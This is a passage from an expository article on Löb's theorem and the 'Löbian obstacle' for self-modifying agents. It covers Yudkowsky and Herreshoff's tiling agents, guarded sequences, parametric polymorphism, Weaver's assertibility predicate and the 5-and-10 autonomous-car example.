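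These cases depend on how many symbols a system needs to prove that it is consistent up to a given proof length. For each number n, the system proves "no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction", which is self-trust for ⊥ with a length limit. Harvey Friedman and Pudlák showed that this proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε > 0, so its length grows faster than log n. Whether about n symbols are enough is an open problem. A program without length limits could settle such questions by reasoning in a stronger theory, such as PA with its consistency as an added axiom, but a program with a length limit can only raise the limit.

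A reasoner with a fixed limit on proof length can thus trust, sentence by sentence, all its proofs up to that length, which PA cannot do for unbounded proofs. This trust requires long arguments that the reasoner must construct again whenever the limit rises. Löb's theorem would apply again to a single proof that covered all limits at once, and an agent would need such a proof to approve a successor without knowing how long the successor's proofs will be.

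## Agents that build successors and act only on proofs

An agent that hands its work to another agent must decide whether to rely on conclusions the other agent has not yet reached. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff modelled this decision mathematically in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, published the paper. In PA a successor was the next number, but in this model it is an agent. It may be a separate machine or a later version of an agent that has rewritten its own code. The model treats both cases alike, since an agent that rewrites its code in effect builds a new agent and lets it take over.

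An agent that improves itself in small steps keeps most of its design, so the design repeats from one successor to the next like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore use the term "tiling" for an agent that approves successors of its own design, which approve successors of the same design, and so on without limit.

### An agent with two registers

In a small example of such a model, an agent can write to two registers, which are memory cells that each hold a number. Its goal is for the two numbers to add up to 8 and multiply to 12. Only 2 and 6, in either order, do this. Any other pair brings a penalty. If nobody writes anything, a harmless default outcome follows.

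The agent reasons in a theory T that contains PA. For each action b, let S(b) be the sentence "taking b leads to the default or to the goal". The agent takes b only if it has found a proof of S(b) in T. This rule is a proof gate, a mechanism that allows an action only when a proof of a specified statement has been found. If the agent finds no proof, it does nothing, which is harmless.

Writing 2 and 6 passes the gate because T can prove that they have the right sum and product. The numbers 3 and 5 have the right sum but the wrong product, 15. T refutes S(b) for that pair, so if T is consistent, the agent never writes 3 and 5.

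The agent can also build a successor with the same theory, goal and rule. The rule applies to building too, so the agent must first prove that building the successor leads to the default or to the goal.

### Vingean reflection

In a case this small, the parent could calculate which numbers the successor will write. It would then have its proof without relying on the successor's reasoning, but it would also have done all of the successor's work. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, conclude more generally that a parent able to check what its successor would do in every situation would already know all the successor's actions, and the successor would be no smarter than the parent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is for humans to predict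 agents smarter than themselves.

Vingean reflection is reasoning about a smarter agent in a way that respects this principle. People already reason this way about chess programs. The online article *Vingean reflection* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its programmers knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, and from this they concluded, without working out its moves in advance, that it was trying to win and would go about it effectively.

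Soares and Fallenstein want an agent to be able to reach such conclusions about its successors very reliably. If humans build an agent that then builds much more capable ones, everything the later agents do depends on how well the first one reasoned. Soares and Fallenstein compare a military drone with an artificial general. Existing methods can verify that a drone's program obeys certain rules of engagement. Verifying a general that has to run an entire war is a different problem, because a general has far more freedom to devise strategies that nobody foresaw.

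The standard theory of rational choice is of little help here because comparing two actions by their expected results requires an agent to work out in advance what it or its successor would do in every contingency. The Vingean principle rules this out. Soares and Fallenstein therefore begin with formal logic, which engineers already use where they need extreme reliability, as in autopilot software. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's model, the principle restricts the form of the parent's statements. The parent may prove claims that begin "for every action b, if the successor takes b", but it does not derive which action the successor will take.

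### The Löbian obstacle

The parent can read the successor's code without running it. It would try to argue from that code and the description of the environment as follows.

| Step | Claim, for every action b | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the successor takes b, then □S(b) | the successor's code |
| 2 | □S(b) → S(b) | trust in the successor's proofs |
| 3 | If the successor takes b, then S(b) | steps 1 and 2 |
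| 4 | If the successor does nothing, the default follows | the environment |
| 5 | Building the successor leads to the default or the goal | steps 3 and 4 |

Steps 1 and 4 are easy. Step 2 is the claim that whatever the successor proves about its actions is true. The parent and successor use the same theory, so □ stands for provability in the parent's theory, and step 2 consists of instances of the self-trust schema. By Löb's theorem, T proves such an instance only if it also proves S(b).

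This causes no trouble for the numbers 2 and 6, since T proves S(b). But T refutes S(b) for 3 and 5, so the instance in step 2, like the one for 0=1, amounts to the claim that T is consistent. The parent cannot prove this claim in T, as it would have to do to rule out that its successor will write 3 and 5.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. If T is consistent, the successor is safe because it will never write 3 and 5, and someone who reasons in a stronger theory can prove this. The parent has only T, so it declines to build a successor that would have served it well. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes the same failure in a related model, where an agent cannot justify even obviously safe changes to itself.

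The obstacle blocks the argument that passes through step 2, but this example allows another argument. The parent could build a successor that adds and multiplies the two numbers before writing them and stops if the results are wrong. It could prove this successor safe without assuming anything about the successor's proofs, because a short calculation settles whether a pair of numbers is acceptable. No such calculation exists for a goal like keeping a power station safe for thirty years, so the successor has to rely on general arguments about the future, which the parent has to judge before seeing them.

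### Successors with weaker theories

A parent that cannot approve a successor with the same theory may still approve one with a weaker theory. Let PA+1 be PA with added axioms that whatever PA proves is true. For each formula φ(x), the added axiom is that for every number n, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n). PA+2 adds the corresponding axioms for PA+1, PA+3 adds them for PA+2, and so on.

An agent that uses PA+3 can approve a successor that uses PA+2, because the axioms of PA+3 supply step 2. That successor can approve one that uses PA+1, which can approve one that uses PA. The last agent can still write 2 and 6 into the registers, but it cannot approve a successor that uses PA. Any successor it approves in this way must use a weaker theory.

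Starting with a larger number only delays the descent to PA. An agent that starts with PA+1,000,000 and rewrites itself a thousand times a day reaches PA after a thousand days. Along the way, its successors also lose the ability to prove some things, such as that the player always wins the hydra game. A hydra is a finite branching tree. In each round the player cuts off one head, and the hydra grows new branches by a fixed rule. The player eventually wins, whatever order she cuts the heads in. For each particular height, PA proves that she beats every hydra of that height, but it does not prove this for all heights at once. PA+1 does, because PA proves that each of those separate statements has a proof in PA, and the added axioms let PA+1 infer that they all hold. A successor with PA may therefore have to reject a plan that its parent with PA+1 could have approved.

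Starting at an infinite level does not help either. The ordinals extend the counting numbers with ω, which comes after all of them, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on. Let PA+ω contain the axioms of PA+n for every finite n. An agent that uses PA+ω can approve a successor that uses PA+n for any finite n, but not one that uses PA+ω. If it picks n to be a billion, the chain can continue for at most a billion more steps before it reaches PA. If an agent starts with PA+(ω+2), its successors can use PA+(ω+1) and then PA+ω, but the next one must again use PA+n for some finite n. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so no starting level permits an endless chain of successors.

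Starting the counter at 10¹⁰⁰ is a reasonable fix if the only worry is that the chain will end, since nobody would notice the limit. The agent still fails to tile in the strict sense, because it can never approve an agent with exactly its own theory, so it cannot approve its own continued operation without change.

### A sequence of theories without an end

The chains above end because each theory certifies one lower in a hierarchy that has a lowest level. Suppose instead that the hierarchy has no lowest level. T₀ has axioms stating that whatever T₁ proves is true, T₁ has the same axioms about T₂, and so on forever. All of these theories contain PA. No theory has axioms about itself, so Löb's theorem seems not to apply, and every agent has a successor it can approve.

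Every theory in such a sequence is inconsistent. To see why, let F be the sentence "at least one theory in the sequence is consistent", and let Q be PA plus the axiom F.

1. T₀ proves F, because it proves that T₁ is consistent.
2. In Q one can argue as follows. By F, some theory Tₖ is consistent. Tₖ contains PA and proves that Tₖ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₖ proves F as well. Everything that follows from Q therefore follows from Tₖ, and since Tₖ is consistent, so is Q.
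3. Q has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem Q is inconsistent, which means that PA refutes F.
4. T₀ contains PA, so T₀ refutes F, which it also proves.

The same argument works for every other theory in the sequence. No theory mentions itself, but F is about all of them together, which is enough to bring back the self-reference.

### Guarded sequences

The second step of that argument needs a general statement, namely that *every* theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's first solution keeps each instance of this statement and makes the general version unprovable. They put a condition, or guard, in front of the axioms of Tₙ:

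ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ).

Here □ₙ₊₁ stands for provability in Tₙ₊₁. The guard ψ(n) is the statement that the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, a standard set theory. ZF is much stronger than PA, and PA cannot prove that ZF is consistent.

If ZF is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, then ψ(n) is true for every n. For any particular n, Tₙ can verify ψ(n) by decoding a single number, and can then use the axioms about Tₙ₊₁ without the guard. An agent that uses T₀ can therefore approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₂, and so on without end. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) points out that no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start, which here is PA.

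The proof that T₀ is consistent uses an auxiliary theory U, which consists of PA and a truth predicate for sentences of arithmetic. If T₀ were inconsistent, U could prove that it was, and could also prove each of the following steps. A derivation of a contradiction must use a false axiom, and the axioms of PA are true, so the false axiom has the form ψ(0) → (□₁φ → φ). Such an axiom is false only if ψ(0) is true, T₁ proves φ, and φ is false. But then T₁ also has a false axiom, so ψ(1) is true and T₂ proves a falsehood, and so on. So ψ(n) is true for every n, which means that ZF is consistent. U would therefore prove that ZF is consistent. ZF proves everything that U proves about numbers, so ZF would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out if ZF is consistent.

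The drawback is that T₀ falsely proves that ZF contains a contradiction. If we add the assumption that ZF is consistent to each theory in the sequence, all the guards hold, and each enlarged theory proves that the next enlarged theory is consistent. The enlarged theories therefore form an unguarded sequence, so by the argument of the previous section they are all inconsistent. Since adding the assumption makes each Tₙ inconsistent, each Tₙ proves that ZF contains a contradiction.

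How much harm this does depends on the agent's goal. The agent with the two registers is safe because T₀ is consistent and refutes S(b) for every wrong pair, so T₀ cannot prove S(b) for any of them. But an agent could fail if its goal is that somebody eventually presses a certain button. T₀ proves that a search through all the proofs in ZF will eventually find a contradiction, so the agent could approve a plan to run this search and press the button when it finds one. The search never ends, so nobody presses the button.

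The agent can fail in the same way without set theory. Suppose it can either press a button today or build a successor for tomorrow. It proves that the successor will act only in ways that lead to the button being pressed, so it leaves the job to the successor. Every later agent reasons the same way, so none of them presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a report on a MIRI workshop, attributes the failure directly to the trust that the guarded sequence was supposed to provide. It adds that a modified version of the sequence, the "consistency waterfall", avoids the failure.

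False theorems are also hard to avoid in constructions of this kind. Yudkowsky's write-up from a December 2013 MIRI workshop presents a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, which states that if every theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the next one sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A nonstandard model satisfies the axioms but contains extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. A theory with only nonstandard models proves some statements that are false of the ordinary numbers. In the case of T₀, the "proof" of a contradiction in ZF has one of these extra numbers as its code.

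### Parametric polymorphism

The second solution uses a single theory for every agent. Its language is that of arithmetic with one new symbol, κ, which stands for some natural number. The theory Tκ consists of PA and, for every sentence φ, the axiom

κ > 0 → (□φ → φ[κ−1]).

This time □ stands for provability in Tκ itself, and φ[κ−1] is the sentence φ with κ replaced by κ−1. If κ is positive, whatever Tκ proves about κ is true of κ−1. Tκ does not determine which number κ is.

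Löb's theorem applies to Tκ, so Tκ cannot prove the whole self-trust schema. It has a weaker version that depends on κ > 0, which it cannot prove. We can prove that Tκ is consistent by interpreting κ as 0, 1, 2 and so on. When κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so all the new axioms are true. Now suppose the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything Tκ proves is also true when κ is n, which is what the axioms require when κ is n+1. By induction, the axioms are true for every natural number κ. Tκ is therefore consistent, and everything it proves without mentioning κ is true of the ordinary numbers, unlike the theorem about ZF in the guarded sequence.

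An agent that uses Tκ has the rule that it acts only after proving that no penalty will occur during the next κ steps. Suppose the parent spends its first step building a successor with the same theory and the same rule. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is positive, the parent checks the first step directly. The successor will act only if Tκ proves that no penalty will occur during the κ steps after that, and the axiom allows the parent to conclude this for κ−1 of those steps. Together with the first step, these make up the κ steps that the parent's rule covers. Parent and successor can use the same theory because the axiom loses one step, but the successor also starts one step later.

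The agents prove only that they are safe for κ steps, where κ is a finite number that their theory leaves unspecified. Since κ can stand for any number, someone reasoning outside that theory can conclude that the agents will avoid a penalty for any number of steps, and hence forever.

The construction also suits goals of avoidance, such as never incurring a penalty, better than the goal of getting the button pressed. A goal of avoidance can be divided into a claim for each stretch of time. But "Somebody will press the button" does not mention κ, and anything Tκ proves must hold even when κ is 0, where the axiom gives no reason to trust a successor. The agent therefore cannot prove that the button will be pressed merely from the fact that its successor has proved it. This protects the agent from the procrastination paradox, but it also prevents the agent from delegating the task based on the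 successor's proofs.

It is also unclear what it would mean for an agent to believe Tκ, since κ is a number the agent can learn nothing about. Researchers later renamed the idea model polymorphism and tried to bring it closer to a working program. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute (2019), the computer scientist Ramana Kumar said his team had built much of the infrastructure and had a better sense of what building a prototype agent would require.

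### Four requirements

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper gives four requirements for judging the two constructions. First, an agent's successors should not fall below a fixed level of deductive strength. Second, the agent should be able to approve successors of its own design. Third, it should do so without predicting their individual actions. The fourth requirement, the naturalistic principle, is that the agent should regard itself as an ordinary part of the world, subject to the same rules as everything else.

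| Requirement | Guarded sequence | Parametric polymorphism |
|---|---|---|
| No fall below a fixed strength | met | met |
| Approval of its own design | only with the next theory in the sequence | met, for safety over κ steps |
| No prediction of individual actions | met | met |
| Agent as part of the world | not met | partly met |

The second row matters in practice because an agent deciding whether to keep its own code is also deciding about a successor. An agent with a strict safety rule and no way to trust its future self would have reason to shut itself down. With the guarded sequence, the agent avoids this only by rewriting itself every time, because it can approve T₁ but not T₀. With parametric polymorphism, the agent can leave its code unchanged.

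The naturalistic principle also has a practical motive. If a designer gave an agent separate rules for changing its own code and for acting on the outside world, the obstacle would be easier to avoid, but the agent could build an outside device that made the changes its internal rules forbade. Some actions, such as adding a processor, would also fall under both sets of rules.

*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* describes two cases in which an agent still cannot use the principle. In the first, an agent short of memory proves a difficult theorem φ and writes it in a notebook. A week later it needs φ again and finds the entry. Because it knows how it works, it can conclude that it must have proved φ, which gives it □φ. But it cannot infer φ from □φ, so it has to repeat the proof. Weaver's proposal, which lets an agent act on □φ as though it were φ, deals with this case but not with the approval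 of successors.

In the second case, an agent faces a hard decision and sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, take action a. The agent can prove that its copy takes only provably safe actions, so it could avoid the work of deciding by taking a too. Parametric polymorphism does not allow this, because it justifies trusting only what a copy will decide later, not relying on a copy for what to do now.

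One reader of the report objected that an agent *should* refuse to imitate here. If it treated the news that it was about to take action a as evidence that a was safe, a reliable predictor could make it take any action by announcing that it would. The report's author replied by requiring that the copy had made the decision on its own. The objection still shows why solutions to these problems are hard to state correctly, because for every decision, some agent must have done the verification that the others rely on.

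Sensors create a further difficulty, because the successor will know things that its parent did not. The parent can examine every possible combination of readings separately, but thirty sensors with two possible readings each produce more than a billion combinations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff instead used a general statement about truth in the environment, which required the full strength of ZF. The parent then needs a stronger theory to approve an agent that uses ZF, and the parent's own builder needs a stronger one still, so the finite descent returns. They expected parametric polymorphism to solve this problem as well, but did not give a proof.

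Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treat the Löbian obstacle as a sign that nobody yet has a good account of how an agent should reason about changes to itself. They do not claim that it will prevent anyone from building AI, and they do not present either construction as a design for a real agent. Fallenstein and Soares write in the abstract of their later paper on Vingean reflection, which appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They chose proofs because these seemed the best available model of abstract reasoning. More recent work on tiling, such as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's *Understanding Trust* (2025), studies agents that maximise expected utility instead.

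## Acting on proofs without asserting that proofs are true

The agents in the tiling model act on their own proofs. When one of them finds a proof of S(b), the statement that taking b leads to the default or to the goal, it takes b without first proving that its proofs are reliable. It needs the self-trust schema only when it considers building another agent with the same proof requirement. There are three ways to get from "φ has a proof" to φ, and Löb's theorem affects each differently.

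### An action rule, an inference rule and an axiom schema

An action rule is part of an agent's program, which searches for proofs in T and takes action b whenever it finds a proof of S(b). T does not contain this rule, so the rule adds no theorems to T.

Adding an inference rule to T would let anyone who has derived □φ write φ as the next line. If T is sound, the rule adds no theorems, because whenever T proves □φ, □φ is true, so φ already has a proof in T. The rule can still save a lot of work, because the proof of φ may be far longer than the proof of □φ.

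The same rule can make a consistent but unsound theory inconsistent. For example, PA with the false axiom "PA proves a contradiction" proves □(0=1), and applying the rule to this gives 0=1.

The rule is harmless in a sound theory only if □ stands for provability without the rule. Suppose instead that the rule allows inferring φ from ■φ, where ■ stands for provability with the rule included. Any proof of ■φ can then be extended to a proof of φ by using the rule once more. The enlarged theory can verify this, so it proves ■■φ → ■φ. When φ is the contradiction ⊥, this is the self-trust instance for the sentence ■⊥. By Löb's theorem, the enlarged theory proves ■⊥, and the rule then gives ⊥. A theory containing PA therefore becomes inconsistent if its inference rule covers proofs that use the rule itself.

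A theory can be extended by adding the axiom □φ → φ for every sentence φ. If □ means provability in the extended theory, then by Löb's theorem that theory proves every sentence. If □ means provability in the original theory, the result is a stronger theory such as PA+1.

| | Form | Theorems it adds to T |
|---|---|---|
| Action rule | when a proof of S(b) appears, take b | none |
| Inference rule | from □φ, conclude φ | none, if T is sound and □ excludes uses of the rule |
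| Axiom schema | □φ → φ for every φ | every sentence, if □ includes the new axioms |

The axiom □φ → φ is stronger than the rule that infers φ from □φ, because the rule applies only when □φ has been derived without suppositions. Löb's proof supposes □L, infers □φ, and then uses the axiom to reach φ while □L is still only a supposition, which the rule does not allow.

### What a proof gate depends on

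With a proof gate, the agent takes b only after finding a proof of S(b) in T, so if T is sound, S(b) is true whenever the agent takes b. The designer assumes that T is sound when making this argument, but the agent never uses that assumption, so its inability to prove that T is sound doesn't make the gate less safe. The argument also works under the weaker assumption that T proves no false sentence of the form S(b), and for the agent with the two registers, consistency was enough.

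The proof checker and the hardware also have to work, and S(b) has to express what the designer wanted, but Löb's theorem has no bearing on these requirements.

### Accepting proofs that a proof exists

A gate that requires a proof of S(b) itself can be needlessly strict. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it in the same theory. When the assistant reports that it has proved the required sentence, this establishes only that the sentence is provable. The machine must still fetch the proof and check every line, although the outcome is already known. In another case, the machine has a short proof that a proof exists, but the proof itself is far too long for the machine ever to write down.

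Changing the action rule solves both problems. The machine may take action b when it has proved either S(b) or □S(b). This builds the inference from □S(b) to S(b) into the action rule, which is safe if T is sound.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) considered a more permissive gate, which allows actions that are provably good, provably provably good, and so on. It lets the agent take action b if T proves □ⁿS(b) for some n ≥ 0, where □ⁿ stands for n boxes in a row. One might hope that an agent with this gate could approve a copy of itself, since all it knows about the copy's future actions is that they are provably good in one of these senses.

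The parent cannot approve a copy that uses the same gate. Suppose the gate accepts proofs with at most five boxes in front of S(b). If the copy takes b, the parent can conclude only that T proves □⁵S(b) or something stronger. That amounts to □⁶S(b), which has one box more than the parent may accept. If the limit were fifty, the parent would need to accept fifty-one. With no limit, the parent knows that some number of boxes is enough but not which number, and its own gate requires a proof with a particular number.

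The designer could instead combine the whole series into one sentence, D(b), "for some n, □ⁿS(b)", and have the agent take b when T proves D(b). From the copy's action, the parent can then infer □D(b), but it needs D(b). By Löb's theorem, T proves □D(b) → D(b) only if it proves D(b), and a sound T does not prove D(b) when b is harmful. The same problem arises with any other sentence in place of D(b).

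If T is sound, the permissive gate allows exactly the same actions as the strict one, because whenever T proves □ⁿS(b), it also proves S(b). The permissive gate therefore makes it no easier to approve a copy, though the agent may find a proof of □ⁿS(b) sooner if it is shorter.

### A car that takes the slow route

In these cases the agent lacks a useful instance of the self-trust schema. *Agency and the unreliable autonomous car*, an essay on LessWrong, gives an example in which having such an instance does harm. It retells the 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent can take either five or ten dollars and its proofs lead it to take the five.

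The car can reach its destination at 1pm by a fast route or at 2pm by a slow one. It has a correct road map and a correct description of its own program. The program lists every sentence of the form "if I take the fast route, I arrive at x, and if I take the slow route, I arrive at y", where x and y are 1pm, 2pm or 3pm. It shuffles these nine sentences and, for each in turn, searches for a proof of up to a million characters. As soon as it finds a proof, it takes the route with the earlier arrival time in the proved sentence.

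Suppose the first sentence after shuffling is P: "if I take the fast route, I arrive at 3pm, and if I take the slow route, I arrive at 2pm". The car can reason about it as follows.

| Line | Claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P has a proof within the limit | supposition |
| 2 | The car takes the slow route | its program, since 2pm is before 3pm |
| 3 | If it takes the slow route, it arrives at 2pm | road map |
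| 4 | If it takes the fast route, it arrives at 3pm | line 2: it does not take the fast route |
| 5 | P | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | If P has a proof within the limit, then P | lines 1 to 5 |
| 7 | P | Löb's theorem |

Line 4 uses the "if" of formal logic, the material conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false. Since the fast route gets the car there at 1pm, P is true exactly when the car takes the slow route. The car therefore takes the slow route if it can prove that it will, and line 6 follows from its program. The two FairBots cooperated for the same reason, but here Löb's theorem makes a bad decision self-fulfilling.

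The car's theory may be sound. P is true, because the car does take the slow route, and the proof search worked as designed. The mistake is to compare the two routes using conditionals, because one of the conditionals must be about a route the car does not take. A commenter pointed out that "3pm" in line 4 is arbitrary and that "pigs will fly" would have followed equally well. The essay's author agreed that this is the central problem, since "if … then" in formal logic does not quite capture what people mean by it.

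A gate that examines only the action it then allows avoids this fault. Even if S(b) is a material conditional, taking b makes its first part true, so the stated result must follow. The car goes wrong because it uses a statement about the fast route as a reason not to take that route.

Another commenter objected that the car derives line 4 only by assuming that it takes the slow route, so it should prove that P is equivalent to taking that route without proving either one. This describes the argument correctly through line 6, but Löb's theorem requires only line 6.

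Others doubted that a machine can contain a perfect model of itself. The author replied that the car needs only enough detail to predict what its program will do, and that a more detailed model would not have saved it. One objection did lead the author to change the essay. In the original version, the car looked for a proof that each sentence was *consistent* with its model of the world. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent theory that meets the usual conditions never proves that any sentence is consistent with it, so every search would have failed. In the revised version, the car looks for proofs of the sentences themselves. The essay gives the technical argument about an 85% chance of being correct.

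### Whether a million characters is too few

Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem covers systems with a limit on proof length, such as the car, which stops at a million characters. One commenter argued that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to the car because it is about systems that can produce proofs of any length, but that is true only of the original theorem.

Let k be the limit and Pₖ the sentence P for a car with that limit. Lines 1 to 6 work the same way for every k, so T can prove in one general argument that for all k, □ₖPₖ → Pₖ. This is the premise of the bounded theorem, so the search succeeds for every k above some threshold, as it does with the two FairBots. Raising the limit therefore does not protect the car.

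A million may not be above the threshold, which depends on the proof system and on the length of the program and the road map. The bound that Duclaux and colleagues proved for their own system, taken at face value, guarantees nothing below about 10³². The true threshold may be far lower, but the essay doesn't calculate one, so it doesn't establish that a car with a limit of a million takes the slow route.

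The order of the sentences also matters. If the true sentence (1pm for the fast route, 2pm for the slow one) comes first, the car can prove it from the map and takes the fast route. Suppose instead that the first sentence has 2pm for the fast route and 3pm for the slow one, and that P comes second. If the car proved the first sentence, it would take the fast route and arrive at 1pm, making the sentence false, so a sound theory has no such proof. But before the car can repeat lines 1 to 6 for P, it has to prove that its first search failed. As with the programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, that proof may be longer than the search limit, in which case the limit could protect the car by accident.

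### Weaver's notion of assertibility

An agent allowed to act on □φ as well as φ still can't act on some conclusions that seem good enough to act on. Weaver describes two kinds of case. In one, which he credits to Cameron Freer, the agent proves "A or □A". Either A is true, or it is provable and therefore true, so the agent should apparently act on A, but it may be unable to prove either A or □A. For example, let A be "T is consistent". T proves "A or □A", because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. If T is sound, it proves neither A nor □A.

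The other kind involves general statements. A machine may prove that for every number n, A(n) is provable, without being able to prove that A(n) holds for every n. Adding the missing step to its theory T would make T inconsistent. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0=1". T can prove that if n does not code such a proof, a calculation confirms this, and if n does code one, T is inconsistent and proves everything. T therefore proves that every A(n) is provable. If T could infer from this that every A(n) is true, it would prove its own consistency.

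Letting the machine ignore all the boxes when it decides what to act on does not work either. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0=1". Without the boxes, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0=1", which is false.

Weaver's solution adds a predicate to the theory, Wφ, meaning "φ is assertible". A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it, which need not be a formal proof in any particular system. The new axioms include φ → Wφ for every formula φ. PA does not prove the corresponding formula for provability, φ → □φ. Weaver defends his axiom by arguing that a proof of φ must be recognisable as a proof, so anyone who has it also has a proof that φ is assertible. Further axioms let W pass through "and", "or" and "for all", and give W(φ → ψ) → (Wφ → Wψ).

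He leaves out Wφ → φ, because adopting that axiom would mean affirming that all proofs are valid, including proofs that use the axiom. He also uses intuitionistic logic, in which one may not assume that a sentence containing W is either true or false. A sentence N equivalent to ¬WN shows why both precautions are necessary. If N held, N would be assertible, but N is equivalent to the claim that it is not assertible. So N does not hold, and the argument goes no further. Adding WN → N would lead to a contradiction, as in Montague's theorem. With the law of excluded middle, "WN or ¬WN", one could prove that 0=1 is assertible.

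Löb's theorem still applies to W. W satisfies all three derivability conditions, since D1 and D3 follow from φ → Wφ and D2 is an axiom. The diagonal lemma also works for W, and Löb's proof requires only intuitionistic logic. The theory can therefore prove Wφ → φ only for sentences φ that it proves. Weaver instead changes what the agent has to prove before it acts.

Under his box rule, whenever φ permits an action, Wφ permits it too. The theory proves, as a single statement, that everything provable in it is assertible. The proof uses a special axiom that all the other axioms are assertible. This axiom is assertible too, by φ → Wφ, and one can then show line by line that everything in an arbitrary proof is assertible. The theory also proves that its own consistency is assertible. The machine can now derive WA from □A and act on it. From "A or □A" it gets WA, and from "every A(n) is provable"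 it gets "every A(n) is assertible" and then "it is assertible that A(n) holds for every n". The false sentence about PA's consistency does not follow, because □φ implies Wφ but Wφ does not imply □φ.

How much reassurance this gives depends on what W means. If the original theory is consistent, one can satisfy all the axioms by letting every sentence count as assertible, even 0=1. "Everything I prove is assertible" is then true but gives no assurance. The assurance comes instead from Weaver's proof, made from outside, that if the original theory is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, the enlarged theory does not prove A, WA, WWA or any longer sentence of this form. For arithmetical statements, the box rule is therefore safe under the same assumption that the ordinary proof gate needs. Consistency is not enough, because if one starts from PA plus "PA is inconsistent", the enlarged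 theory proves W(0=1).

The box rule lets a machine use an assistant's results but not hand over its work to the assistant, because the machine would then have to endorse in advance every judgement the assistant might make. Weaver therefore suggests forbidding the assistant to act, so that it only proves theorems for the machine. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean that it may not change certain parts of its code. The restriction removes the obstacle because every proof must still pass the machine's original gate before it leads to an action. The original machine, or at least its gate, must then control actions indefinitely.

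Weaver also offers a construction for successors that do act. Agent i may take an action if it proves that the goal follows with κᵢ copies of W in front, where κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1, so each agent's requirement has one W fewer than its predecessor's. The parent knows that its successor's actions provably meet the successor's requirement. Turning "provably" into one more W gives the parent's own requirement. The permissive gate failed because of this extra box, but here the parent's requirement allows for it.

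The values of κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on cannot all be ordinary numbers, because a sequence of natural numbers cannot decrease forever. The axioms are still consistent, since any contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and a large enough κ₁ satisfies those. Weaver admits that the result has a nonstandard flavour and thinks this is probably unavoidable unless the problem changes. The parent must also be able to prove that its successor will do something. The agents' requirements in this construction no longer respect the box rule.

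### Keeping trust outside the logic

Some people conclude that the Löbian obstacle comes from mistakenly expecting an agent to justify trust in its logic from within that logic. In their view, a formal system only manipulates symbols, and whether its theorems are true depends on what the symbols stand for, so no agent can establish their truth by deriving more theorems. For example, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling will reach false conclusions about some games by valid steps, for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. Any agent that relies on its reasoning therefore assumes, outside its logic, that the reasoning fits the world. It can extend this assumption to proofs in the same logic from any other source, and revise it if experience shows it was wrong.

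Critics ask how believing "T is sound" would change what such an agent does. If it adds the belief to its axioms, it has a stronger theory that can establish T's soundness but not its own, and the chain of ever weaker successors returns. If it keeps the belief out of its axioms and nothing else about it changes, the belief has no effect on its actions. It still takes only actions that meet its criterion for acting, and building a copy of itself does not meet it. Critics also point out that an agent can use a line of reasoning without having endorsed it, but another agent deciding whether to rely on the first agent's future conclusions needs some reason to expect them to be true.

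Defenders of the outside view answer that any definition of trust under which an agent cannot trust itself must be a bad one. They propose that both agents accept only proofs in T, and they treat whether the second agent will act on those proofs as a separate problem. This proposal is similar to Weaver's assistant, and it leaves the original problem of delegation unsolved.

As the defenders argue and the proof gate shows, failing to prove □φ → φ gives an agent no reason to doubt its proofs or stop acting on them. But the critics are right that the tiling agent, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff defined it, will not build its copy whatever anyone believes about T, and that a solution has to change the agent.

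The change could be a second action rule, under which an agent builds a successor if T proves that the successor runs the same two rules. A program can refer to its own rules in the same way that L refers to itself. If T is sound, every ordinary action by any agent in the resulting chain rests on a proof in T, and a designer can verify this without T proving its own soundness. The successor may search for proofs faster than its parent, as long as its rules and theory stay the same.

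But the designer has permanently fixed which successors are acceptable, and the agents cannot justify that decision in T or extend it to a successor with a better theory. The rule also treats building an agent differently from other actions, which violates the naturalistic principle, so it depends on recognising which actions count as building an agent. The procrastination paradox also arises again for a goal such as getting a button pressed.

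## Agents described by their beliefs instead of their proofs

Few agents reach conclusions by searching for proofs in a fixed theory. People don't, and economists and computer scientists usually describe rational agents by what they know or believe. Löb's proof can still apply to such agents, because it depends only on the logical behaviour of □. Let Bφ mean "the agent believes φ, or will at some point". If the agent and B meet the proof's requirements, the agent can believe Bφ → φ only if it believes φ.

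### Smullyan's reasoners

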